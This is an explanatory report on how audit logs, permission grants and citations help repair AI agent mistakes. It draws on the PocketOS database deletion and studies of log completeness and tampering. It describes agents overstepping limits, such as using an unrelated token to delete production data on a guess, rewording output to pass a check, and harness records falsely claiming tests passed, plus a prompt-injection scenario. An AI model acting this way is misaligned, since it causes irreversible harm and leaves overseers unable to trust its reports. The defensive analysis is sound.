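# Audit logs, permissions and citations as tools for recovering from AI agent errors in enterprise systems

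## What has to be known before an agent's mistake can be repaired?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as databases, email and payment services, over several steps. Companies let agents change customer records, send messages, make payments and run servers, and some of those actions are mistakes. Repairing a mistake usually requires a backup of whatever the agent damaged, or a new action that offsets the damage. It also requires knowing what happened. For that, companies look to audit logs, which list actions in chronological order, permission records, which set out what an agent may do, and citations, which link a statement or an action to its source. A deletion at the software company PocketOS in April 2026 is a good first example because both the customer and its supplier wrote about it in detail, and because it shows the difference between what records can provide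 and what only a backup can.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to run reservations, payments and customer records. It lost its live production database on 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Its founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. A coding agent (Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6) was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a test version of the system. When it hit a credential mismatch, it searched for an API token, a string of characters that lets a program into another company's service, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains at Railway, the cloud provider that hosted PocketOS. The agent used it to send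 Railway a single request, volumeDelete, and in nine seconds Railway's system deleted the storage volume that held the production database.

According to Crane, Railway kept the volume's backups on the same volume, so the deletion erased them too, and the newest copy he could find was three months old. He restored it and spent the Saturday helping rental firms rebuild their bookings from Stripe payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than thirty hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover anything newer.

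Reports of the outcome disagree, mostly because some of them end before the data was recovered. Techzine, following Crane's first account, reported that PocketOS could not fully recover the data of the past few months. As of August, the guide *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) still described the backups as unrecoverable. But Crane had announced on Sunday 26 April that Railway had recovered the data. In *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, an ABC News report of 30 April, Leib (2026) cites both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, as saying that the data was restored 30 minutes after the two men were in touch. Writing for Railway on 28 April, Mahmoud Abdelwahab stated in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the customer had all its data back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's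 entire database* (2026) described the recovery as "apparently in full". The later account deserves belief because the customer and supplier agree on it, even though they had just been quarrelling in public. However, neither Abdelwahab's post nor Crane's announcement gives a count of rows, so the claim that all the data was recovered rests on Railway's word.

The data came from Railway's "disaster backups", offsite copies it keeps in case hardware fails or a data centre is lost, even for customers who haven't set up backups. Railway also changed how its API, the interface for programs, handles the deletion request that had done the damage. The API used to delete a volume at once, while customers who deleted one from the dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), Railway's changelog entry of 1 May, extends the 48 hours to the API. With this method, which engineers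 call a soft delete, the system marks the data as deleted and erases it later.

### How an agent acts, and who writes it down

A model by itself only produces text. The code around it, called the harness, assembles a prompt from instructions, files and the results of earlier steps, and passes it to the model. It then checks the output for a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format, for example to run a command or query a database. The harness runs the call, adds the result to the prompt and repeats the process. At PocketOS, Cursor supplied the harness, and the tool call that did the damage was a short command that sent a web request to Railway.

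Deleting the volume was a side effect, meaning a change that an agent makes outside itself. Opening the file that contained the token changed nothing, so a record of side effects alone would omit it, even though an investigator would want to see that step more than any other except the deletion.

An audit log is a time-ordered record of actions, kept for later examination. A grant is a recorded permission that lets an agent do stated things for a stated time. An authorization server, the system that hands out access, issues it. A citation links a statement or an action to the source given as its basis. The table shows a small example of what each might have looked like at PocketOS. The request, the start of the volume's identifier and the token's scope are real, and the rest is invented.

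| Record | Who writes it | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| Audit log | The harness, and separately Railway's API | 24 April, 15:42:07. Request: volumeDelete. Volume: 3d2c42fb. Token: no. 7. Result: success |
| Grant | Railway, when Crane creates the token | Token no. 7. Owner: Crane's account. Allows: everything in the account. Expires: no date set |
| Citation | The agent, through its harness | "Volume 3d2c42fb belongs to staging." Source: staging configuration file, line 12 |

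Measured against the definition, the PocketOS token was a poor grant. It named no agent and no task, and Railway describes it as long-lived.

### Five questions for the responder

Whoever repairs an agent's mistake needs to find out what the agent did, what authority it acted under, what information it acted on, what else changed as a result, and what can still be reversed.

A log should establish what the agent did. This was easy at PocketOS, where Crane and Railway published the same command with the same volume identifier, but other cases are less clear. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) checked 253 reported agent incidents against more detailed sources. They corrected 76, usually to fix a number, date or model name, and found two that their sources contradicted. One was a headline saying an agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish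 television show, though the broadcaster's own investigation blamed human error. A company that blames the wrong person or system will revoke the wrong access and leave the real fault in place.

Asking the agent is a poor substitute for a log, because the model composes its explanation afterwards. Crane quoted such an explanation at length, and Landymore, in *Claude Deleted a Company's Entire Database*, rightly criticizes his account for relying on it. Sometimes the agent leaves no explanation at all. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) ran small open-weight models against test databases. In at least a fifth of the damaging trials, the agent left no usable report, usually because it had used all 15 of its permitted turns before writing one.

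Crane and Railway contradict each other about token permissions. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens have no scopes and that each one is in effect an administrator's key. Abdelwahab wrote that Railway offers tokens for a whole account, one workspace or one project. He wrote that this token covered the whole account, and that the process of creating a token did not make the choice obvious. A permission record would show what the token allowed, but it would show what Crane meant to allow only if someone had also recorded the token's purpose. The scope also determines how much a responder has to check. Because a token for the whole account reaches every workspace in it, the responder has to check all of them for other changes, and has to revoke the token before anything uses it again.

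Nothing in the request, as Railway printed it, identifies the sender as an agent, and Abdelwahab notes that the API accepted it as it would have accepted an ordinary deployment script. In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, Aaron Rose of the security firm Check Point argues that an agent needs its own account and audit trail. With these, Railway's log would have distinguished the agent's requests from Crane's. Making that distinction matters more for agent errors than for break-ins, since there may be no intruder to find. Of the 72 incidents with real-world harm that Wang and colleagues studied, 62 involved no attacker. These figures come from published reports and don't measure how often agents fail, but a responder who searched only for stolen credentials or malware would find nothing in a case like PocketOS.

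The least is publicly known about what information the agent had. The agent explained that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, without checking whether the two environments shared the volume. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that the public account never reconstructed the instructions the agent received. A citation could have helped if the harness had required the agent, before any deletion, to name its source for the claim that the volume belonged to staging. If the source was a configuration file with a wrong entry, someone would have to correct the file or the next agent would repeat the mistake. If the file was right, the fault lay in how the model used it. An empty source field would have suggested a guess, and the harness could have refused the call for that reason alone.

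Citations are more useful for repairing wrong answers than wrong deletions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that a bereavement fare could be claimed after purchase. The policy required an application before booking, and a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay a total of 812.02 Canadian dollars. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim*, observe that the public decision does not show that the airline produced any record of what the chatbot had retrieved or which version of the policy applied. With a reliable citation on the answer, the airline could have found out whether one of its own pages was wrong and looked for other customers who had received an answer from the same page.

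Repairing a mistake also requires knowing what else changed, which no single log can show. Railway's log could end with the deletion of the volume, but on Saturday morning people were arriving to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of who they were. After the three-month-old backup was restored, Stripe went on billing newer customers who had no account in the restored database, and Crane expected the reconciliation to take weeks. Anything the firms entered into the old copy over the weekend would also have had to be merged with the data that Railway recovered on Sunday. When Kaya and colleagues tested restoring MySQL and MariaDB databases from backup, the lost rows came back, but an administrator account that the mistake had created remained, and checking only the data would have missed it.

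Reversing the deletion required a backup, because a deletion's log entry includes the volume's identifier but not its contents. Permission grants and citations don't include the contents either. Crane could rebuild some bookings from Stripe, the calendars and the emails only because these happened to hold partial copies of the data.

Somebody also had to know that a backup existed. Railway had an offsite copy all weekend while Crane worked from one that was three months old. Abdelwahab admits that the deletion made the customer's own backups look unavailable in the dashboard. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee told a customer who had lost a volume on 13 April that the same API request was immediate and permanent. At PocketOS, eleven days later, it proved reversible. Other customers cannot count on the same rescue. In the thread *accidental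 DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had erased a group of tables inside a running database asked for it and was told that this was very different from deleting a whole volume, for which Railway keeps safeguards. A company therefore needs to list its copies beforehand, with the age and location of each and the kind of damage it covers.

Insurers need to know nearly the same things. Leung and colleagues want an outsider to be able to establish, without relying on the company's memory, what state the system was in, what inputs shaped its behaviour, what permissions applied, what it did and how that caused the loss. Their list understandably omits reversal, since they are concerned with proving a loss. They grade the evidence in a case from 0 to 3 and give PocketOS a 2, which on their scale requires retained records matched across the AI, identity,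 tool and business layers. That grade looks generous, because the public accounts establish the request, the token and the recovery but contain little evidence of the steps leading up to the request beyond the agent's own explanation.

### Prevention, stopping and repair

Kaya and colleagues separately tested measures that prevent mistakes and measures that repair them. To test repair, they used a script to apply 22 typical mistakes to four database systems, with and without the minimum backup that each vendor documents. With the backup, every loss of the rows they were tracking could be undone. To test prevention, they had live agents work under the restricted permissions that vendors recommend. Those restrictions ended the loss of original rows on two systems, Valkey and Kafka, but left it almost unchanged on four others, including PostgreSQL and MySQL, because the recommended permissions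 block commands that drop a whole table but still allow an agent to delete rows. The researchers added this count after seeing their first results, and their models were small, so the proportions may not carry over to stronger agents, though the gap in the permissions does not depend on the model.

Stopping an agent can come too late to prevent damage. At PocketOS, one request did all the damage, so there was nothing to stop. Antipov (2026) describes another case in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Russian for "The database is destroyed. I am to blame"). In July 2026, an agent running Claude Opus 5 passed a personal project's live database to a tool that expects a disposable one and wipes it. The agent stopped to check for damage and reported the loss to the developer at once, but the tool had already reset all 22 tables, and backups saved only part of the contents.

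In the clearest case for keeping the two apart, the repair did more harm than the original error. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, by the engineer Alexey Grigorev (writing as alexeyondata), describes how he was using the agent Claude Code on 26 February 2026 to move a website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The agent used Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud resources and lists the ones it manages in a "state file". Grigorev had left that file on his old computer, so Terraform treated his existing systems as missing and began to build them again. He noticed and cancelled the run, but the duplicates it had already made remained.

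He then told the agent to delete only the duplicates, and copied the old state file over for comparison. The agent replaced the current file with the old one and ran Terraform's destroy command. The old file listed the live systems of DataTalks.Club, a platform for online courses, and the command removed them, including a database with two and a half years of students' work and its automated snapshots. A separate log of what the cancelled run had created would have provided a safe list of what to delete.

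AWS's event list showed that a backup had run at two that morning, but Grigorev could not find a snapshot. Support staff found one that he could not see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. He has since set up a nightly job that builds a new database from the latest backup and runs a test query on it.

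## What does an audit log record about an agent, and what does it leave out?

Grigorev learned that a backup had run by reading AWS's event list, not anything his agent had written. Several systems can log a single action by an agent, each recording only the part it handled. What an investigator can establish depends on which logs exist, which fields they contain, and whether anything connects their entries.

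### One email in four logs

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, works through the case of an invented firm whose agent can read a folder of documents, summarize them and email them. Before the agent sends an attachment to anyone outside the firm, a person must approve a grant that names the recipient and the file. On 4 March 2026 the agent sends such an email, and its log gains this entry:

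| Field | Value | What an investigator can answer with it |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation identifier | tx-19 | Which entries in other logs belong to this email? |
| Agent | doc-agent/2.4.1 | Which agent acted, and in which version? |
| Subject | user:alvarez | On whose behalf did it act? |
| Tool | send_email | What kind of action was it? |
| Argument: recipient | The recipient's address | Who has the document now? |
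| Argument: attachment hash | 9f2c… | Which file went out? |
| Authorization | Grant g-5531, with the name of the server that issued it | Which permission did the agent rely on, and who can confirm it? |
| Time | 10:02:14 | What happened before and after? |

A correlation identifier is a shared code that several systems write into their logs so that an investigator can match the entries for one action. The attachment hash is a short string that a program computes from a file, and it changes if the file changes.

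This entry comes from the harness trace, the running log of prompts, model outputs and tool calls. Three seconds earlier, the authorization server logged that Alvarez had approved grant g-5531 for the same recipient and file. The mail gateway, which handles all the firm's external email, logged the delivery one second after the agent's entry, along with a fingerprint it had computed itself. A fourth log, from the underlying database or cloud platform, would show that the agent's credentials were used to open the document before the email went out, but Zhao's example doesn't include one. For companies on Amazon's cloud, AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails* describes CloudTrail, a log of calls to AWS's own interfaces, as a complement to the agent's trace.

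None of the four logs could replace the others. Only the harness trace is likely to contain the prompt and the steps that never left the harness. The authorization server's log shows what a person approved, but not whether the agent used the approval. The gateway's log shows what left the firm, though perhaps only under an account name. For another email in Zhao's example, a person could also have used that account, so the gateway's entry did not establish that the agent was the sender. The platform's log shows which files or rows somebody opened with the agent's credentials, but not why. If the correlation identifier is missing, the investigator has to match entries by time and content, which becomes guesswork once an agent sends many similar emails a minute.

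### Measuring what a log contains

The position paper *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, April 2026) names five dimensions of auditability. Action recoverability is whether the log lets someone reconstruct what the agent did. Lifecycle coverage is whether the log covers the stages of the run, including retries and approvals. Policy checkability is whether the log contains enough to decide if an action complied with a rule. Responsibility attribution is whether an action can be traced from the component that acted back to the person who started the task. Evidence integrity is protection against unnoticed changes to the log.

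They define three of their measures as fractions:

- Action coverage is the number of relevant actions with at least some trace in the log, divided by the number of relevant actions that took place. Tool calls, database queries, file operations, approvals and handovers to other agents all count as relevant.
- Record fidelity applies only to the actions that the log covers. For each one, take the fields needed to reconstruct its effect and work out what share of them the log contains. The average of these shares is the record fidelity.
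- Lifecycle phase coverage is the number of phases the log shows, divided by the number of phases that occurred.

One of the paper's scenarios shows how the three measures can differ. An agent looks up customer records and sends an email, and the log shows only those two actions. It omits that a policy check blocked the first version of the email, the agent rewrote it, and a person approved the second version. Action coverage is 2/4 if the relevant actions are the query, the blocked attempt, the approval and the sent email. Record fidelity is (4/4 + 2/4) ÷ 2, or 0.75, if each logged action needs four fields and the query's entry has all of them but the email's entry lacks the recipient and the text. Lifecycle phase coverage is only 2/6 if the run had six phases (query, first attempt, block, rewriting, approval, sending). Anyone reading this log would see no sign of a problem, and could not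 tell whether the agent had corrected the email or just reworded it to get past the check.

A fraction gives a missing phase of one step the same weight as a missing phase of a thousand steps, so the paper also counts the steps, or the time, in the unrecorded phases. A system qualifies as auditable when every required measure reaches a threshold the company sets, but the paper gives no method for choosing the thresholds.

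These fractions are hard to calculate in practice because the denominator is the number of actions that took place, and a log with gaps omits some of them. A company can calculate action coverage in a rehearsal where it knows what the agent did, or by comparing the log with a separate record such as the mail gateway's, but not from the agent's log alone. Nian and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem for phases, because without markers for the start and end of each phase, an approval that never happened looks the same as one that nobody recorded.

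The paper's evidence that public agent software falls short is weaker than its framework. A scan of six open-source projects produced 617 security findings, 64% of them about tools that accept unchecked input from the model. The paper uses these findings as a stand-in for poor logging, but they don't measure what the projects log. The scanner also seems prone to false alarms. When the researchers ran a later version on the AI assistant OpenClaw, automatic sorting marked 615 of the 680 findings as probable false positives.

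### How one missing field can make a rule uncheckable

When a company checks an agent's log against a rule such as "a person approves each external email first", it may find that the agent complied or violated the rule, or it may be unable to tell from the log. Nian and colleagues call this last result undecidable. They prove that a rule is undecidable if any field it requires is missing from every entry relevant to the rule, because a decision requires all of those fields.

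This is not a deep result, by the paper's own account. It matters because a log's format is fixed in advance. If the format has no place for a field, every entry lacks that field, and recording more events won't add it.

AWS's guidance provides a realistic format to try this on. It recommends a standard set of fields that includes the time, a trace identifier, an agent identifier, a session identifier, the type of operation, the reason for the decision, and the outcome. Take a company that records exactly these seven and has three rules for its email agent:

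1. The agent sends at most 50 emails an hour.
2. A person approves each email to an outside address before the agent sends it.
3. The agent never attaches a file from the payroll folder.

The company can check the first rule from the times and operation types. It can't check the second, which requires the recipient and the approval, or the third, which requires the attachment, and more entries in the same format wouldn't help. The field for the agent's reasons might mention a recipient, but the model wrote that text and it may be wrong. If the company also logged the tool's arguments, including where each attachment came from, it could check the third rule. To check the second, it would also need a record of approvals.

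The proposition applies to all the available records together, so a field missing from the agent's log may be recoverable from another record. The mail gateway's log, for example, could supply the recipients. In Zhao's example, the missing information about one email, tx-31, can't be recovered this way. The agent's entry lists no grant and no correlation identifier, and a storage migration has destroyed the authorization server's log for that hour. Zhao rightly refuses to call this a violation, because Alvarez may have approved a grant whose record is now gone. Somebody repairing the damage would have to treat the email as unresolved and find out some other way whether the recipient should have the file.

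An audit log with missing fields can still help a responder find errors, because it can prove some violations even when it can't prove compliance. Suppose a rule says that the agent may email only addresses on a list, and only after approval. An entry that shows an email to an address off the list proves a violation, even if the log has no field for approvals. Without that field, however, the log can't show that an email to a listed address complied with the rule.

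### What ordinary traces miss

Most traces contain prompts and tool calls. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, November 2026) collects evidence on what they leave out. In one study it cites, researchers replayed existing agent runs through a program that checks sequences of actions against rules. The logs rarely included approvals and never included times, so the program could not tell an approved risky action from an unapproved one and flagged 29.3% of the harmless runs.

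Blocked attempts and retries are worth logging, though they are easy to leave out because they seem to have changed nothing. A blocked attempt shows what the agent was trying to do, which helps reviewers find any second attempt by another route. A retry may have repeated an action that had already succeeded. If a payment request times out and the harness sends it again, the company may have paid twice, and a log with only one "payment" entry would not show that.

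Traces also tend to record what each step did but not what information it relied on. At PocketOS, the missing information would have been why the agent believed it was deleting a staging volume. A full copy of the prompt narrows the search, but a prompt can contain dozens of files and tool results, and the investigator still has to infer which ones the agent relied on.

When the prompt becomes too long during a run, many harnesses replace the older turns with a summary, a step called compaction. In a test that Shah and Kathrotia cite, compaction kept on average only 17% of the constraints that users had set. An instruction such as "don't touch production" can be lost, and the trace will then show an agent that broke no instruction in its current prompt. Some harnesses also keep a long-term memory by saving notes between runs and later merging them. Merging can remove the record of where a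 claim came from, so a customer's remark that refunds over $500 are fine might look like company policy months later. Shah and Kathrotia report that notes gained authority they should not have had in 48 of 49 tested combinations of memory system and model.

OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for software traces, has conventions for AI agents. It divides a trace into "spans", each a timed record of one operation. According to Shah and Kathrotia's description of the conventions in November 2026, spans record times, component roles and tool call identifiers, but not how far to trust a source, what compaction removed, where a merged memory came from, or how many times an agent has used one approval. A company that adopts the standard gets a good timeline but will have to add those missing fields itself.

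### Recording what moves between prompt, memory and the outside world

Shah and Kathrotia propose that the harness write a record whenever it moves information between the prompt, the session's history, long-term memory and the outside environment. They define eight such moves, which they call audit points.

| Transfer | What happens | What the harness should record |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | A web page, file or tool result enters the prompt | Source, labels for trust and sensitivity, fingerprint, the tool call that produced it |
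| Context assembly | The harness loads rule files, tool descriptions and memories | Fingerprints of each, and which memories it admitted |
| Compaction | A summary replaces older turns | Identifiers and user constraints kept or dropped, and a pointer to the full transcript |
| Memory write | The agent saves a note for later runs | Source passages, the writer, the note's authority, the result of any check |
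| Consolidation | The harness merges or rewrites notes | Source passages, authority, and which notes it replaced or withdrew |
| Action | The agent changes something outside itself | Tool, arguments, the information behind the call, the approval and how often the agent has used it, time |
| Rollback | The harness returns to an earlier state | Which copies of the files, transcript and memory it restored, the state of the model server, and effects already final |
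| Delegation | The agent hands work to another agent | The task, information and permissions passed on, and the result |

Each of the eight records identifies the step, the component that acted and the person responsible, and lists the inputs, the outputs and the checks the harness ran. The input and output identifiers are the most useful part, because one record's output becomes another's input, which lets an investigator follow the chain backwards.

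Shah and Kathrotia give an example in which an agent reads a web page that contains a hidden instruction. Because the page is long, the harness compacts the prompt and loses one of the user's constraints. The agent saves some of the page's content as a note in memory. In a later session, it retrieves the note and takes a forbidden action. The harness then restores the files but leaves the old session's state on the model server. A log of tool calls would contain the forbidden action and little else. With records of the other steps, an investigator could trace the action to the note and the note to the web page, and would also find the dropped constraint and the incomplete rollback.

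A model server stores intermediate results from the prompt to avoid processing the same text again, and these can remain after a rollback. In one test the paper cites, leftovers from an abandoned attempt changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the text was no longer in the request. Commercial model providers often hide this state, in which case the harness can only record that the state was unavailable and send the prompt afresh.

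The scheme addresses the gaps in ordinary traces well, and in the paper's own test on 240 runs it exposed many more faults than a log of tool calls did. But it depends on the harness reporting accurately, and an agent that bypasses the harness leaves no record. A program can compare identifiers before and after compaction, but some checks, such as recognizing that a paraphrase has weakened a constraint, need a second model, and hostile text in the prompt could mislead that model too.

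### The cost of recording

Nian and colleagues argue that thorough records are practical, citing a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per tool call. The figure comes from a test of AEGIS, a firewall for agents (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026). AEGIS intercepts each tool call, extracts the text from its arguments, scans it for 22 patterns of attack or data leakage and applies the company's rules. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and records the decision. Over 1,000 consecutive calls on a local installation, 95% of the delays were at most 14.7 milliseconds and 99% were at most 23.1. Users would not notice these delays because a language model usually takes between one and thirty seconds to respond.

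Most of that 8.3-millisecond delay comes from intercepting the call, a round trip to the AEGIS server, the scan and the rules, rather than from logging. When Shah and Kathrotia timed their own records over 20,000 operations, the median was between 12.5 and 22.1 microseconds for seven of the eight transfers and 81.6 microseconds for compaction, at least a hundred times faster than AEGIS's full check. The 8.3 milliseconds also excludes the time a person takes to decide. When AEGIS holds a call, the agent stops and can wait for up to five minutes.

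Storage is a larger concern at scale. Shah and Kathrotia's records average 524 bytes, so a run with a thousand transfers produces about half a megabyte, and a million such runs a day produce about half a terabyte. The full texts that the records point to take up additional space. For agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, a thousand archived screenshots can take up hundreds of megabytes or more.

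### When the log is missing

Sometimes only the agents' output survives, copied into a report or an email. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, tested whether the text can show which of several agents wrote each part. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Their method shifts these probabilities slightly, in a pattern that depends on each agent's secret key. An auditor who holds all the keys then scores each short stretch of text against every key and marks a boundary where the best match changes.

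In the first experiment, groups of four, five or six agents worked together in a chain, a star or a tree. The method assigned between 81.8% and 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. The recovered passages overlapped with the true ones by 0.81 to 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the recovered order of handovers scored 0.91 to 0.95 for similarity to the real order. Two general-purpose language models working from the text alone got fewer than 33% of tokens right. Older watermarking methods, which the researchers adapted by giving each agent its own key, are a fairer comparison. They assigned 74% to 84% of tokens correctly, so the new method led by two to seven percentage points.

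The second experiment used Who&When, a collection of failed runs with labels for the agent at fault and the decisive step. With the agents' names in place, the benchmark's three search procedures found the responsible agent in 35% to 54% of cases. Without the names, they found it in at most 4.2%. When the researchers used the hidden signals to restore the names, the figure rose to between 21.5% and 24.5%, so an investigator who relied on this method would still blame the wrong agent more than three times out of four. The procedures found the decisive step in at most 14.7% of cases.

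The method also must be in place before an error occurs, and heavy rewriting degrades the signal. It identifies who wrote a passage but not which tools an agent used, so it could not have helped after a deletion like the one at PocketOS. A company might use it for reports that several agents write together, but that would not justify keeping less detailed logs.

### What the rules require

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. This requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment delaying it took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028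 for AI built into regulated products. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites late technical standards and late national arrangements as reasons for the unexpectedly heavy burden on companies.

Many enterprise agents will fall outside the Article 12 duty, which depends on what the system is for. An agent that screens job applicants is probably covered, while one that maintains a car rental firm's database probably isn't. Zhao points out that even where Article 12 applies, it does not specify which records would settle a particular question.

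A more specific draft standard, AIMS (AI Identity Management System), comes from a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. The September 2026 version sets seven minimum fields for an audit record. According to Zhao, these include the action that the agent requested but not the arguments that determine its effect. An entry could therefore meet the minimum by showing that an agent sent an email, without showing to whom. At PocketOS, such an entry could have contained "volumeDelete" without identifying the volume. Guidance from the security organization OWASP asks companies to log these arguments, and AIMS would be much more useful for recovery if it did the same.

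Other drafts may fill part of the gap. One IETF draft would tie each authorization to a fingerprint of the agent's request. An investigator with a copy of the request could confirm that it was the one authorized, but could not recover details such as the recipient's address from the fingerprint alone. IETF's *Verifiable ACRs* (2026) proposes a common format for an agent's messages, tool calls, reasoning traces and system events, and IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026) builds on existing standards for delegated access. All of these drafts are works in progress, and none creates a legal duty.

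### Privacy and retention

The fields most useful for repair are often the most sensitive. AWS advises companies to remove personal data before it reaches the log, and says this is the only reliable point to do so. But email addresses are personal data, so if a filter removes them all, no one can tell from the log who received a file by mistake.

Shah and Kathrotia suggest keeping keyed hashes of identifiers in the log and putting tool arguments and other full text in a separate store that is encrypted or open to few people. A keyed hash is a fingerprint that only the holder of a secret key can compute. Separating the records this way seems better for recovery, because a responder with permission can still get the recipient's address, though the company then has a second sensitive store to protect. The separation doesn't settle how much a company may lawfully keep. In *Auditable Agents*,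 Nian and colleagues concede that full records can conflict with the EU data protection principle that organizations should hold no more personal data than they need, and they offer no worked-out solution.

Retention limits can also remove the records needed to trace an agent's error. AWS suggests keeping debugging logs for 7 to 14 days, operational logs for 30 to 90 days, and compliance logs for one to seven years. Those periods suit mistakes noticed quickly, but an agent with long-term memory can act on a note long after the conversation that produced it. Shah and Kathrotia therefore want the harness to keep the source conversation for as long as the note exists. If the company files that conversation as an operational log, it will be deleted within 90 days under AWS's suggested limits, while the agent may use the note for years.

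## Can an investigator trust the log?

At the invented firm in Zhao's worked example, the agent's log for March passes every technical check, but it lists three external emails with attachments while the mail gateway's log lists four from the same account. A responder who used only the agent's log would contact three recipients and never learn that a fourth person might also have a document.

A log can be trustworthy in three separate ways. It has integrity if nobody has changed its entries since the harness wrote them. It is complete if every relevant action has an entry, and it is true if the entries match what happened. The March log has integrity but may not be complete. Financial auditors have long made such distinctions, and Zhao notes that an international auditing standard separates whether recorded events took place from whether the books include every event.

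### How hash chains and signatures work

A hash chain is a log format in which each entry carries a fingerprint of the one before, so that later edits show. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a permission system for agents, builds its chain in three steps:

1. The program gives each new entry the next number in sequence.
2. It joins the previous entry's hash, the new number and the new entry's contents, written in a fixed format.
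3. It runs the result through SHA-256, a standard hash function, and stores the resulting fingerprint with the entry.

In symbols, h(n) = SHA-256(h(n−1), n, contents(n)), starting from a fixed h(0). To check the log, a program recalculates every hash from the beginning. If someone changes the recipient in entry 2, the recalculated h(2) no longer matches the stored one. If they overwrite the stored hash as well, entry 3 fails the check, because its hash depended on the old h(2). Deleting entry 2 also leaves a gap in the numbers.

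The chain has two weak points even as a protection against editing. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for AI-designed genomes, notes that the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, so someone can cut off the latest entries and leave a log that still verifies. Anyone who controls the whole store can also change an entry and recalculate the hashes from that point on. The remedy for both is to give the latest hash and the number of entries to another party at regular intervals, so that a shortened or rebuilt chain no longer matches the outside copy.

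A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer combines the entry with a private key to produce a short code, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that this private key produced the code for exactly this entry. Someone without the private key can recalculate hashes but can't forge signatures. Nian and colleagues therefore rank signed logs above hash-chained logs, and hash-chained logs above logs that merely accept new entries and refuse changes. The ranking assumes that anyone who might alter the log can't access the private key. In *Agentic process evidence* (2026), both the signing key and the log store sit outside the tools that the agent can call.

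Hash chains and signatures protect only the integrity of the entries the harness supplies. If the harness records a failed test as passed, the program hashes and signs the false entry, and the check still succeeds. If the harness omits an action, there is no entry to hash, and the sequence numbers show no gap because only entries are numbered. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for tamper-evident agent logs, lists completeness as a non-goal.

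Numbering actions at the point they pass through can reveal missing log entries. In *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed architecture for investigating groups of agents, separate programs number each model call, tool call, message between agents, memory write and handover. If an entry later goes missing, it leaves a gap in the numbering, but only on the channels those programs monitor.

### False records that pass the check

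*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests how far an outsider can check the record that a harness writes. The title comes from the courtroom rule that a party's own account of its conduct is not proof of that conduct.

A review of the source code of sixteen open-source agent frameworks, most of them for programming, found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that ran the agent. Three kept a log that accepts only new entries, but the same software that ran the agent wrote it. One of those three added a checksum. The other thirteen kept no such log. A language model read the code and had to quote a file and line for each verdict. A model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen and also found no framework that qualified. No person re-judged this particular verdict. The sample also excludes closed-source products such as Claude Code,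 so it is weak evidence about commercial enterprise platforms.

The researchers then added a hash chain to the log of one harness, aider, and modified aider to falsify the log as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence reporting that the agent had rerun the tests and that all of them had passed. The chain verified in all 28 runs. This was expected, because a hash chain detects only changes made after an entry is written, but it is useful evidence against any supplier's claim that "tamper-proof logs" prove what an agent did.

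The more worrying result came from SWE-agent, a harness that nobody had modified. SWE-agent accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sends several in one reply, SWE-agent refuses the reply and asks for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the refusal. It treats some calls with unexpected arguments the same way. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the model, 37 of 412 tool calls were missing, and the gaps affected 19 of 28 records. SWE-agent had refused nearly all of the missing calls, so most were attempts that had no side effects. But a responder would still want to see them, and nothing in the records suggests that any are missing. Dai and colleagues compared 365 unaltered records in all with an outside account, and 33 would have misled a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent.

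### What readers notice

If the harness can't verify its own record, a careful reader might still spot the errors in it. Dai and colleagues tested this by having five harnesses work on fourteen short programming tasks. Eight tasks recreated failures from real production systems, and six came from a public benchmark of software bugs. Each harness did each task twice with Claude Sonnet 5, for at most seven minutes per run, which made 140 runs. The researchers later repeated the runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro and, on three of the harnesses, with GPT-5.5.

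Three models and a panel of volunteers read the records. They also received the output of the failing test before the run and the final changes to the code, both from outside the harness. The researchers copied 115 records and removed, rewrote or added one item in each copy. They never showed a model an original and its copy in the same session, and they never showed a volunteer both.

| Reader | Named the software fault | Called an altered copy altered | Called a clean original altered |
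|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% of runs | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% of runs | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% of runs | 49% | 20% |
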